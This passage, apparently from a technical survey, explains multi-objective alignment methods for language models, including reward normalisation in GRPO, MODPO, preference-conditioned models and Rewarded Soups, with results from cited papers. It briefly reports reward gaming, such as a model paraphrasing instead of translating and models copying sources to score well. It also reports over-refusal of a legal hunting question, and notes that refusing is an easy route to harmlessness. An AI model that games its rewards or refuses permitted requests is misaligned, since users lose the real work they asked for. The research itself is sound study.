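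The usual remedy is to put the rewards on a common scale before applying the weights. One way is to score a sample of responses from the reference model, subtract each reward's mean and divide by its standard deviation. Only the division affects the optimum. Other ways are to rescale each reward linearly to run from 0 to 1, or to replace each score with its rank among other responses.

Each of these methods has a drawback. A standard deviation measured before training goes out of date as the policy changes, the 0-to-1 scale depends on the most extreme scores in the sample, and ranks ignore the size of differences. Rescaling also changes the effect of the KL penalty. Dividing the combined reward by 10 without changing $\beta$ keeps the policy as close to the reference model as multiplying $\beta$ by 10 would.

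### Normalising several rewards in GRPO

Many developers now use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) instead of PPO. GRPO has no value model. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each one with the rest of the group. If $R_j$ is the combined reward of response $j$, its advantage is

$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

Dividing by the standard deviation of the total reward doesn't solve the scale problem, because it rescales all the advantages in a group by the same factor. A reward with a large spread still determines which responses get the highest advantages. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) proved in *MO-GRPO* that, for uncorrelated rewards and large groups, the correlation between a reward and the advantage equals that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. They simulated two rewards with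 standard deviations of 1 and 5, for which the formula gives correlations of about 0.20 and 0.98.

The same researchers trained small language models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Readability scores varied more than accuracy scores. Training Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60, and an AI judge preferred its translations to the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time. In one example, the trained model paraphrased the source in simple English instead of translating it into Japanese, and the output scored 0.99 for readability.

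Their remedy, MO-GRPO, normalises each reward within the group before adding them up. With preference weights included, the advantage becomes

$$A_j = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, \frac{r_{ij} - \mathrm{mean}(r_i)}{\mathrm{std}(r_i)}$$

where $r_{ij}$ is the reward of response $j$ on objective $i$. The AI judge preferred this version to the untrained Llama model 68.8% of the time, although readability rose only to 0.69.

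Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, used the same step to solve a different problem. Suppose a response can earn one point for being correct and one for having the right format, and GRPO compares two responses. Whether their totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71, so the model learns no more from succeeding at both objectives than from succeeding at one. Normalising the rewards separately gives −1.41 and 1.41 when the totals are 0 and 2. Liu and colleagues then normalise the sum across the whole training batch to keep its size stable. In five runs on a task that required a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, average accuracy was 32.8% with their method and 30.2% with GRPO.

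Separate normalisation is a problem for personalisation because it in effect divides each of the user's fixed weights by the spread of the corresponding reward, which differs from prompt to prompt. The weights then no longer describe what the policy learns. For example, if one of two responses is better by a full point on helpfulness and the other is better by 0.01 points on harmlessness, normalisation makes both gaps the same size, so with equal weights they cancel out. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves more generally that two responses with equal combined rewards can receive different advantages. It counts this as a benefit, because ordinary GRPO discards how each response reached its total.

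*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) keeps the weighted sum and changes only what GRPO divides it by. In the paper's example of four responses and three rewards, one reward with a large spread supplies 91% of the variance of the total. CorrGRPO replaces the covariances in that variance with correlations, which don't depend on scale. On four programming benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on seven rewards solved 51.5% of problems on average, against 48.9% with GDPO and 47.3% with GRPO. However, the change affects only the size of each update. It would not help the student, because brevity would still dominate the sum.

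Weights may not work as intended even when the rewards are on a common scale. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. With the weight on correctness fixed at 1, lowering the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a mathematics competition, by at most 1.3 percentage points with both GRPO and their own method. The share clearly rose only when the weight was lowered to 0.25. Shortening an answer is much easier than solving a hard problem, so the model learned it first under almost any weighting. *SAW* (2026) also found that rewards with equal weights improve at different speeds, and proposes changing the weights during training.

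Giving the length reward only when the answer was also correct worked better. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Under this reward, lowering the weight on length steadily relaxed the limit. The reward depends on correctness and length together, like the pharmacist's preference for balanced answers, so it is no longer a weighted sum of two separate qualities. The developer can calculate it for each response.

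### Conflicting gradients

A training step changes the parameters in the direction that most increases the reward, called the gradient. With several objectives, the step follows the weighted sum of their gradients:

$$g = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, g_i$$

*A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective* (2026) points out that gradients in different directions interfere with each other when a method simply adds them. For example, in a network with only two parameters, the gradient might be (4, 1) for helpfulness and (−2, 1) for harmlessness. Equal weights give a step of (1, 1). The effect of a small step on an objective is proportional to the dot product of the step and that objective's gradient, so helpfulness changes by 4 + 1 = 5 and harmlessness by −2 + 1 = −1. The step makes the model more harmful, although a step of (0, 1) would have improved both objectives.

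This is sometimes justified, because on the Pareto front no step improves every objective, and the weights determine which one to sacrifice. But far from the front, the policy may lose harmlessness needlessly and have to relearn it later. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of weighted losses in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*. They adjust the gradients to reduce the conflict, and prove that their method converges to points where no small step improves every objective, while respecting the user's weights.

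An older rule, due to Désidéri, uses the shortest vector among all weighted averages of the gradients. In the example, this is one third of the first gradient plus two thirds of the second, which gives (0, 1). The rule either finds a step that improves every objective or shows that there is none. The gradients alone determine the proportions, so a personalised method has to bring in the user's preference weights some other way.

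Conflicts between rewards also appear during training. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the relevance reward rose quickly for the first 250 steps and then fell, while completeness fell and then rose, before all three rewards settled. In the mathematics experiment by Liu and colleagues, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached a full score for length within about 100 steps while its accuracy dropped. Accuracy later recovered, but under GRPO it began to decline again after about 400 steps.

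Reinforcement learning is prone to such swings because the policy learns from its own responses. When one reward changes how the policy writes, it also changes the examples from which the policy learns about the other objectives. Zhou and colleagues argue that conflicting objectives therefore make an already unstable method less stable, and training has to succeed again for every set of weights. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) notes that normalising the rewards doesn't remove the conflict, because they are still combined in a single update. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) also describes conflicts between rewards as an ongoing challenge.

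### One model for many sets of weights

A developer can avoid the repeated runs by training a single model that takes the preference weights as part of its input. During training, each prompt comes with weights drawn at random from a distribution $p$, and the reward for the response uses those same weights:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{w \sim p}\left[\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, w)}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, r_i(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, w) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)\right]$$

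Such a policy is a *preference-conditioned model*. If the network could represent any policy and training were perfect, it would learn the MORLHF optimum for each set of weights that $p$ can produce. A real network uses the same parameters for every set of weights, so what it learns for one user affects what it does for another.

The simplest input is text, as in Prompted-MORL, a baseline in the Personalized Soups paper that states yes-or-no preferences in the prompt. *Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) puts target reward values in the prompt and uses supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. It must then convert a user's weights into target scores, which requires knowing the range of each reward. Conditional Language Policy (2024) also changes the parameters. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as feeding the user's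 weights into the network's attention layers. A related method, Panacea, places them inside low-rank adapters.

*Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) combines weights in the prompt with DPO. For each prompt, the algorithm draws weights rounded to one decimal place and writes them at the start, for example "Helpfulness: 0.8, Harmlessness: 0.2". The current policy then writes two responses. Reward models score both on every objective, on scales of roughly 0 to 1, and the response with the higher combined reward becomes the winner in an ordinary DPO update. Unlike standard DPO, the method generates new comparisons as the policy changes, without human labelling.

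The researchers tested versions of Google's PaLM 2 on two trade-offs, helpfulness against harmlessness and a summary's quality against its faithfulness to the text. At 11 sets of weights, the method's front dominated those of Rewarded Soups, Rewards-in-Context and a prompt-conditioned model trained with reinforcement learning. Averaging the parameters of two single-objective models, each trained with online DPO, scored higher on each separate objective but gave worse trade-offs between them. An AI judge not used in training also favoured the method, with win rates 3 to 15% higher than the baselines'.

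He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, give the weights a second role in their method, Multi-Objective Control. The policy still maximises the combined reward, but it also pays a penalty when its average rewards are too far from the weights themselves. Someone who sets the weights at 0.7 and 0.3 should get average rewards close to 0.7 and 0.3. The training objective is

$$c_1 \sum_{i} w_i J_i \;-\; c_2 \max\big(0,\; \mathrm{MSE}(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{r}], w) - \phi\big)$$

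where $J_i$ is the PPO objective for reward $i$, MSE is the mean squared difference and $\phi$ is a tolerance. At each step, the algorithm chooses $c_1$ and $c_2$ by a cheap approximation to the shortest-vector rule. This avoids a separate pass through the network for every objective, and the researchers could train a 7-billion-parameter model on one graphics processor.

In MORLHF, a weight of 0.3 on harmlessness only sets how much an extra point of harmlessness counts. The penalty in Multi-Objective Control also makes the weight a target, so a policy loses points if it overshoots 0.3 by more than the tolerance. This is meant to make the model follow the user's stated balance rather than simply score as highly as possible. The target is meaningful only if the rewards are on a scale comparable to the weights.

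He and colleagues trained Llama models on 11 sets of weights and compared the hypervolumes of the resulting fronts:

| Method | Humour and helpfulness | Harmlessness and helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Objective Control | 14.18 | 10.22 |
| MORLHF | 6.77 | 9.05 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.69 | 9.26 |
| Rewarded Soups | 6.10 | 8.91 |

The comparison somewhat favours Multi-Objective Control because the MORLHF baseline had only five sets of weights, and adding points can enlarge a hypervolume but never reduce it. The paper also measured how well the order of the outputs matched the order of the weights. Both methods had a perfect rank correlation of 1.00, so the evidence that Multi-Objective Control offers better control than MORLHF is weaker than the evidence that it produces a better front. All the scores came from reward models, not human judges.

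### Weights that are rare in training

The choice of $p$ decides which users the model practises for. Researchers usually draw the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which has a concentration parameter $\alpha$. With two objectives, the distribution gives these shares of training prompts:

| $\alpha$ | Weight above 0.9 on the first objective | Weight between 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 13% |
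| 1 (uniform) | 10% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.09% | 47% |

With $\alpha = 5$, fewer than one training prompt in a thousand has weights like those of a user who cares almost exclusively about the first objective. Such weights become rarer with more objectives, even under uniform sampling. With three objectives, uniform sampling gives the first a weight above 0.9 in only 1% of prompts.

Gupta and colleagues varied $\alpha$ and found two kinds of failure. On helpfulness and harmlessness, low values produced a model that could be helpful or harmless but not balance the two. On summarisation, high values produced a model that wrote much the same kind of summary whatever the weights. In both cases the model lost the behaviour it had been trained on least. They avoided the problem by choosing $\alpha$ separately for each task, and got the best results at 1.0 and 0.7.

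He and colleagues tested four random sets of weights that had not appeared in training. They found no obvious loss of performance, and Multi-Objective Control beat Rewards-in-Context in most cases. But the training weights ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, so every new value was within 0.05 of one used in training. The test shows that the model can interpolate across small gaps, but it doesn't show how well the model performs in regions that training barely covered.

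Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, make the distribution itself part of the training. Their method, MAESTRO, sets the policy against an adversary that looks for the weights it serves worst:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\alpha}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}\big[J_w(\pi)\big]$$

Here $J_w$ is the average combined reward at weights $w$, and $\alpha$ has a separate value for each objective. The prompt states the weights in words, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." Training starts by sampling weights uniformly, then alternates between two steps. In the first, the policy answers eight prompts with sampled weights, and the algorithm ranks the responses on each objective and shifts $\alpha$ towards weights whose responses ranked poorly. Ranking prevents a reward with a larger numerical scale from dominating the adversary's choice. In the second, PPO trains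 the policy on 64 prompts with weights from the new distribution. The adversary chooses a distribution rather than the single worst set of weights because that set could change abruptly between steps, and training would neglect the others.

The experiments with Llama-2-7B show why no fixed sampling distribution is safe. On harmlessness and helpfulness, Lee and colleagues got their best fixed-sampling results with $\alpha = 5$, even though extreme weights were rare. The same setting gave the worst results on humour and helpfulness, where the front collapsed. Sampling near the extremes restored it. Whether a model fails at some weights therefore depends both on how rare those weights are in training and on how the objectives interact, which a developer can't easily know in advance.

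MAESTRO matched or beat the best fixed setting on both pairs. It had the highest hypervolume on all three pairs of objectives studied, and its fronts matched or exceeded those of eleven separate MORLHF policies with less than a tenth of their training time. On the BeaverTails safety dataset, its worst result across weights was also better than any other method's worst result. On humour and helpfulness, however, its front was only comparable to that of Bone Soups, a variant of Rewarded Soups.

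A shared model should not be able to beat fully trained separate policies at their own weights, since MORLHF trains each policy to maximise the combined reward at those weights. Where MAESTRO and Multi-Objective Control beat them, the MORLHF runs had probably not reached their optimum, or the shared model had moved further from the reference model. The comparison is thus between methods run with the amount of training that is practical. The adversary can also waste training, because responses may rank poorly either when the policy needs more practice or when the objectives conflict so strongly that no response does well on both, and more training only helps with the first.

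Lee and colleagues also scored the existing responses with reward models that were not used in training. MAESTRO stayed ahead, while the scores of Rewards-in-Context fell sharply, which suggests that it had learned the quirks of its original reward models. In one example, a user asked which animals they could hunt for fun. With the full weight on helpfulness, MAESTRO listed deer, ducks and other game. At equal weights, it added advice about licences and local laws. With the full weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer, although the question was about a legal hobby.

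## MODPO: the same goal without reinforcement learning

MODPO, Zhou and colleagues' method, extends DPO to several objectives and so avoids the reinforcement learning that makes MORLHF compute-intensive and unstable. It still trains a separate model for each set of objective weights, but each run is an ordinary classification task on a fixed dataset, and the code is only two lines longer than DPO's.

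A developer can't run DPO directly on the combined reward because labellers judge each objective separately. They say which response is more helpful or which is safer, not which is better for a user who weights helpfulness at 0.3. MODPO therefore uses labellers' comparisons for one objective and reward models for the rest.

### Deriving the loss

Call the objective that has comparison data $k$, and let $\pi_w$ be the optimal policy for the preference weights $w$. (The subscript in $y_w$ still means the winning response.) The closed-form optimum, solved for the reward, applies to the combined reward as it does to any other:

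$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, r_i(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Moving the other objectives to the right-hand side and dividing by $w_k$ isolates the reward for objective $k$:

$$r_k(x,y) = \frac{1}{w_k}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x) - \sum_{i \ne k} w_i\, r_i(x,y)\right]$$

The labellers' choices on objective $k$ follow the Bradley-Terry model, so they depend only on the difference between $r_k$ for the two responses. The term with $Z(x)$ is the same for both and cancels, as it does in DPO. Replacing $\pi_w$ with the policy $\pi$ being trained, and the true rewards for the other objectives with reward models, gives the loss:

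$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MODPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{w_k}\left(\log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right) - m\right)\right]$$

$$m = \frac{1}{w_k}\sum_{i \ne k} w_i \big(r_i(x,y_w) - r_i(x,y_l)\big)$$

This loss replaces the factor $\beta$ in the DPO loss with $\beta/w_k$ and subtracts a *margin* $m$, which measures how much better the winning response is on the other objectives. If $w_k = 1$, the margin is zero and the formula reduces to DPO.

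### What the margin teaches the model

Suppose a user cares equally about helpfulness and safety, and $\beta = 0.1$. Labellers have compared responses for helpfulness, and a reward model scores safety. The factor $\beta/w_k$ is then 0.2, and the margin is the difference between the two responses' safety scores. Before training, the policy is identical to the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss depends only on the margin.

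| | Preferred answer is less safe by 2 points | Preferred answer is safer by 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | −2 | 2 |
| Probability the untrained model gives the label | 88% | 12% |
| Loss | 0.13 | 2.13 |

The loss is small when labellers prefer the less safe answer because, before training, the model's implicit overall scores for the two answers are equal. If one answer is 2 points less safe but scores the same overall, it must be 2 points more helpful. A label that marks it as more helpful agrees with this, so the model has little to learn. If the preferred answer is instead 2 points safer, the equal overall scores imply that it is less helpful. The label contradicts this, so training has to raise the answer's overall score, and the update is about seven times larger.

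Over many comparisons, the model can learn to avoid the answer that most labellers chose. Suppose 73% of labellers find answer A more helpful than answer B, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. If A is also 2 points safer, its combined reward is 1.5 higher than B's, and the optimal policy multiplies the odds of A by $e^{15}$, or about 3.3 million. If A is 2 points less safe, its combined reward is 0.5 lower than B's, and the policy divides the odds of A by $e^{5}$, or about 148.

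In the second case, the untrained model predicts that A will win 88% of helpfulness comparisons, but A wins only 73%. B wins less often, but each of its wins causes a much larger update, so training lowers the probability of A on average. This depends on having some labels that favour A and others that favour B. Most datasets have one label per pair, so the model has to learn the balance from similar pairs. If it were trained repeatedly on a single label favouring A, it would keep making A more likely, however unsafe A was.

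### What the equivalence assumes

Zhou and colleagues prove that the substitution loses no generality. For any reward on objective $k$, some policy represents it exactly, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt and so doesn't affect comparisons between responses to the same prompt. MODPO and MORLHF therefore have the same optimum in theory, but only if several conditions hold.

The reward models in the margin must be exact. With equal weights and $\beta = 0.1$, overrating the safety of one answer by one point multiplies its final odds by about 148. MORLHF's optimum is equally sensitive. The rewards must also be on a scale comparable to the Bradley-Terry reward for objective $k$, so the scale of each reward matters as much in MODPO as in MORLHF.

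Data coverage is a larger difference between the two methods. MORLHF trains on new responses that the policy generates, while MODPO learns only from responses already in the dataset. If all the responses in the dataset are prose, the loss contains no direct information about answers in verse, and the probability of such answers after training depends on how the network generalises.

Finally, the network must be flexible enough to represent the optimum, and training must reach it. Neither method fully meets these two conditions in practice, which is why their results can differ.

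### Very small weights and missing comparisons

The formula divides by $w_k$, so it is undefined when the user gives no weight to the objective that has comparisons. It is already difficult to use when that weight is small. Suppose the weight on helpfulness is 0.01 and the difference in safety is the same 2 points. If the preferred answer is safer, the margin is 198, the initial loss is about 198, and the update is more than fifty times larger than with equal weights. If the preferred answer is less safe, the margin is −198, and both the initial loss and the update are practically zero.

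The optimum itself still approaches the policy for safety alone, which Zhou and colleagues used in their safety experiment. They trained the harmlessness reward model with DPO, which yields a language model whose log-ratio to the reference model serves as the reward. That language model is already the right policy for a user who cares only about harmlessness, so they used it directly at a weight of zero. A developer who has comparisons on both objectives can also swap the objectives' roles and take the comparisons from the one with the larger weight. The choice of dataset and the form of the reward model made no consistent difference in Zhou and colleagues' tests.

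If no objective has comparisons, for instance because labellers only marked errors in single responses, MODPO needs a dummy objective. The developer takes pairs of responses, labels the winner at random, and puts all the real rewards in the margin. Because random labels favour neither response, the model does best by predicting a 50% chance for each. It does this only when the difference between its log-ratios for the two responses matches the difference in their combined reward, so training on the random labels teaches it the real objectives.

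### Safety alignment

Zhou and colleagues' first experiment used 10,000 items from BeaverTails, in which people had compared responses to provocative prompts separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They started from Alpaca-7B and trained models with weights on helpfulness from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. Besides MORLHF, they compared MODPO with three simpler methods:

- **Best-of-n** samples many responses from the reference model and returns the one with the highest combined reward. The researchers used 64 or 128 samples.
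- **DPO soups** trains one model with DPO on each dataset and averages their parameters in proportion to the preference weights, as in Rewarded Soups.
- **DPO loss weighting** trains one model on both datasets at once, multiplying each dataset's DPO loss by its preference weight.

DPO loss weighting looks much like MODPO but has a different optimum. When both datasets contain the same pairs, it averages the labellers' probabilities, whereas MORLHF and MODPO average the rewards. Suppose 99% of labellers find answer A more helpful and 30% find it safer. With equal weights, loss weighting fits an average probability of 64.5%, equivalent to a reward gap of 0.60. Averaging the two reward gaps gives 1.87, so loss weighting understates the nearly unanimous judgement on helpfulness.

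The researchers first used synthetic feedback. Two public reward models, trained on the full BeaverTails dataset, relabelled the comparisons and later scored the results, so the true objectives were known exactly. MODPO's front was at least as good as MORLHF's at both values of $\beta$ tested, 0.1 and 0.5. MODPO was generally better on helpfulness, while MORLHF was slightly better on harmlessness. Zhou and colleagues suggest that harmless behaviour is easy to find with reinforcement learning because a model can be harmless by refusing to answer.

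The two methods moved equally far from the reference model at $\beta = 0.1$. At $\beta = 0.5$ MODPO had a clearer lead, but it also moved somewhat further from the reference model, so part of that lead may come from a weaker constraint in practice. MODPO beat DPO soups and DPO loss weighting at both settings.

With the real human labels, MODPO again had a better front than MORLHF, and each MODPO model took less than a third of the GPU time. The scores were win rates against the reference model, judged by language models and not by people. GPT-4 judged harmlessness, but its content policy prevented it from judging the helpfulness of answers to such prompts, so the older GPT-3.5 did that.

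### Long-form question answering

The second experiment used the question-answering data from Fine-Grained RLHF, with LLaMA-7B as the starting model. Zhou and colleagues combined people's overall preferences with one of three other objectives: relevance, factuality or completeness. The weights on overall preference were 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. They reused the published reward models for the margin, so they only had to train the policies.

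MODPO beat MORLHF on all three pairs of objectives when the models trained with each method were a similar distance from the reference model. The gap was largest for relevance and factuality, whose reward models give only +1 or −1 to each stretch of text. Zhou and colleagues think that mixing these abrupt rewards with a continuous one makes MORLHF's gradients noisier.

Reward models trained on the same data also scored the results. This should have favoured MORLHF, which maximises such scores directly, so its lower front suggests that its training did not reach the optimum. Best-of-n scored far higher than both methods, but it chose its answers using the same models that scored them, so the researchers left it out of the main comparison.

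When overall preference had a low weight, some models avoided factual errors and omissions by copying the source passages, which satisfied those objectives but was unhelpful.

Zhou and colleagues ran one test with three objectives. The first version combined relevance, factuality and completeness, and used random labels because none of these objectives came from comparisons. Copying improves both factuality and completeness, so this version risked having only two distinct objectives, and they ran a second with overall preference in place of completeness. MODPO's Pareto front dominated MORLHF's in both versions.

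The researchers list several limits of their work. Apart from this test, they studied only two objectives at a time. They assumed that preferences combine linearly, relied on automatic evaluation, and did not try multi-turn dialogue or mathematical reasoning.

### A test with six objectives

In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy*, Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues (2026) applied MODPO to a harder domain, psychotherapy. They surveyed 335 people with recent experience of mental illness about what they wanted from a therapist, and built 150 patient profiles from the answers. GPT-5 played these patients and ranked responses to posts from mental-health forums. The researchers then fine-tuned Mistral-7B in several ways. The table shows average win rates in comparisons between seven models on 600 test questions, with profiles not used in training.

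| Method | Empathy | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on empathy alone | 93.6% | 47.8% |
| MODPO, equal weights | 77.6% | 62.6% |
| Joint-loss DPO | 70.8% | 62.7% |
| DPO soup | 52.5% | 58.4% |

Joint-loss DPO, the researchers' own variant, sums the weighted log-ratios for both objectives in a single DPO loss. It matched MODPO on safety but was significantly worse on empathy.

A second model combined safety with five therapeutic qualities, such as active listening and respect for the patient's autonomy. Patients strongly preferred it to the untrained model overall, but its advantage on safety shrank and was no longer statistically significant. Beikzadeh and colleagues attribute this to spreading the training signal over more objectives. Any weighted sum has this effect, since safety counts for half of the total with two equally weighted objectives but only a sixth with six.

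The paper also argues that including safety in the reward prevents a model from pleasing patients at the expense of safety, but a weighted sum doesn't guarantee this.

Six licensed clinicians compared the second model with the untrained one on 100 questions, without knowing which was which, and preferred the second model on every criterion. Zhou and colleagues had no such human evaluation. The comparison doesn't show that MODPO is better than other training methods, because the only alternative was the untrained model. The clinicians also agreed on overall preference little more than chance would predict (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.048, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers pooled the rankings of 50 profiles for each training question, so the model learned what the average patient wanted on each objective and was not personalised to any individual, despite the paper's title.

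### When the labels conflict

The most specific criticism of MODPO concerns pairs in which one response is better on one objective and worse on another. *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found such conflicts in 53.83% of the BeaverTails pairs it examined. In HelpSteer, a dataset that rates responses on qualities such as correctness and verbosity, the share was 11.86% with three objectives and 17.94% with five.

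In DPO loss weighting, if a pair's two labels conflict and the weights are equal, the two gradients cancel exactly at the start of training, and the model learns nothing from the pair. To test other methods, Li and colleagues built training sets of equal size in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of pairs conflicted. The fronts of both MODPO and DPO soups fell as the share of conflicting pairs rose. At 90%, DPO soups scored little better than the untrained model.

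Removing the conflicting pairs is not a good remedy, however. With fewer conflicts, the fronts also became shorter, so changing the weights had less effect on the model. When one response is better on every objective, every user should prefer it whatever their weights, so a model can learn how to treat users with different weights differently only from conflicting pairs.

Li and colleagues instead add a third response that beats both originals. They train one model per objective with DPO, combine the models through multi-objective decoding to generate new responses, and prompt the models to criticise and revise these responses. They keep a response only if it scores higher than both originals on every objective under the models' implicit rewards. They then train the models on comparisons between the new response and each original, where the objectives no longer conflict.

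This raised average scores on BeaverTails by 2.1 points for helpfulness and 3.0 for harmlessness over the baselines. The filter was imperfect, since independent reward models scored the new BeaverTails responses much higher on harmlessness but about 0.4 points lower on helpfulness. The method gave no benefit on pairs that didn't conflict, which supports the researchers' explanation of why it works.

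The same experiments also compared the older methods independently. MODPO generally beat DPO soups and DPO loss weighting, as Zhou and colleagues had found, but multi-objective decoding beat all three.

### Doing without reward models

Chen and colleagues address conflicts in the gradients instead of the data. Their method, RACO, needs no reward models, because every objective has its own comparisons and its own DPO loss. It starts from the weighted sum of the gradients and adds a correction that favours the objective making the least progress. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, an unrestricted correction gave a large share to the objective the user cared about less, so RACO caps each objective's share at its preference weight.

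One test used Reddit summaries, where the better summary was also the longer one in 60% of pairs. When quality and brevity had unequal weights, DPO loss weighting generally improved the more heavily weighted objective at the other's expense, while RACO improved both. On BeaverTails, RACO won most of the comparisons judged by GPT-5.1.

Chen and colleagues did not test MODPO, and they wrongly write that it needs separate reward models for different weights. Zhou and colleagues train the reward models once and reuse them. RACO provably converges to a stationary point of the weighted DPO loss. It may take a better route there than ordinary loss weighting, but both methods have the same target, which differs from the optimum of MORLHF and MODPO.

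*AMoPO* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) removes the reference model as well. It uses the average log-probability of a response's tokens as its reward, and adds each objective and a target score to the prompt. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, it had a win rate of 63.9% with a 14-billion-parameter model, compared with 55.7% for MODPO and 58.6% for SimPO, a single-objective method.

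These figures are weak evidence about personalisation, because the benchmark measures general quality and a method could do well on it without responding to a user's weights. In its standard form, AMoPO draws the weights at random during training instead of taking them from the user. The distribution it draws from is based on how confident the model is about its tokens.

### Thresholds in place of weights

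In *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025) question what weights such as "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" would mean, and note that users seldom express their wishes this way. Their method, MOPO, maximises one primary objective while keeping every other objective above a minimum.

The minimum is a probability of winning a comparison. For instance, a developer can require the model's responses to beat a baseline policy's on safety at least 60% of the time. A threshold on rewards would be harder to set because rewards have no natural zero point. MOPO enforces each minimum with an adjustable multiplier, as Safe RLHF does. Estimates from a finite dataset can be too optimistic, so the method applies the threshold to a cautious lower estimate of the win probability.

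Agnihotri and colleagues report that MOPO came close to the true Pareto front on artificial problems where the front is known, and dominated the baselines in fine-tuning language models on human preferences. But each minimum applies only to an average over responses, as Safe RLHF's limit does.

### Avoiding repeated training

Even with these changes, MODPO needs an extra training run for each new set of weights, which is its main practical drawback. Preference-conditioned models such as that of Lee and colleagues avoid these extra runs. Developers also have to repeat MODPO whenever they replace the underlying language model, as Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *MetaAligner*. They propose a separate model that rewrites any other model's answers to improve the objectives named in its prompt. It works even with commercial models whose parameters are secret, and they tested it on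 ten models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet. But the prompt only lists the objectives, so a user can't specify how much each one matters.

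## Rewarded Soups: averaging the parameters of models trained on single rewards

Rewarded Soups avoids this repeated training by averaging the parameters of models that were each trained on a single reward. The averaged model is not guaranteed to write sensible text, so much of the research behind the method is about when averaging works.

### The recipe

Rame and colleagues divide the method into three phases:

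1. **Training.** The developer takes one supervised fine-tuned model and runs reinforcement learning on it separately for each reward, keeping all other settings the same. This gives one set of parameters $\theta_i$ per reward.
2. **Selection.** The developer chooses coefficients $\lambda_i$, which are non-negative and sum to one, and averages the parameters:

$$\theta_\lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i\, \theta_i$$

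3. **Inference.** The averaged parameters define a single network, which runs as fast as any of the originals.

Suppose one parameter is 0.50 in a model trained for completeness and 0.60 in a model trained for brevity. The nurse's coefficients are 0.2 for completeness and 0.8 for brevity, so the parameter is 0.58 in the nurse's model. The student's coefficients are reversed, which gives 0.52. The same calculation applies to every other parameter that training changed.

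If the developer knows a user's preference weights, the simplest choice is to use them as the coefficients. Otherwise, the developer can try a range of coefficients and keep the set that scores highest on a few examples of what the user wants. This requires generating and scoring text, but no further training.

### Why averaging might fail

A network's output is not a linear function of its parameters, so averaging two good networks can produce a useless one. Consider a network with two hidden units. Each unit multiplies the input by a number, replaces a negative result with zero, and multiplies what is left by a second number. The network's output is the sum of the two results:

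$$f(x) = a_1 \max(0, b_1 x) + a_2 \max(0, b_2 x)$$

With $a_1 = b_1 = 1$ and $a_2 = b_2 = -1$, the output always equals the input. Swapping the two units changes all four parameters but not the output. But averaging the original and swapped versions sets all four parameters to zero, so the averaged network always outputs zero. Large networks have many interchangeable units, so two networks trained from different random starting points can do the same job with incompatible parameters.

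The problem is much smaller if the two networks start from the same parameters and don't move far. Suppose a network computes $abx$ and starts with $a = b = 1$. One training run raises $a$ to 1.1 and another raises $b$ to 1.1, so both trained networks multiply their input by 1.1. Averaging their parameters gives a network that multiplies it by $1.05 \times 1.05 = 1.1025$. If each run had raised its parameter to 2 instead, both networks would multiply by 2 and the averaged network by 2.25. Making the change ten times larger therefore makes the error a hundred times larger.

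Rame and colleagues give a general version of this argument. When two models are close, averaging their parameters gives approximately the same result as averaging their outputs, with an error proportional to the squared distance between the models. Averaging the parameters also means running only one model instead of two.

### Linear mode connectivity and model soups

Two trained networks have *linear mode connectivity* if performance doesn't collapse anywhere on the straight line between their parameters. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, measure this by the height of the error barrier between them:

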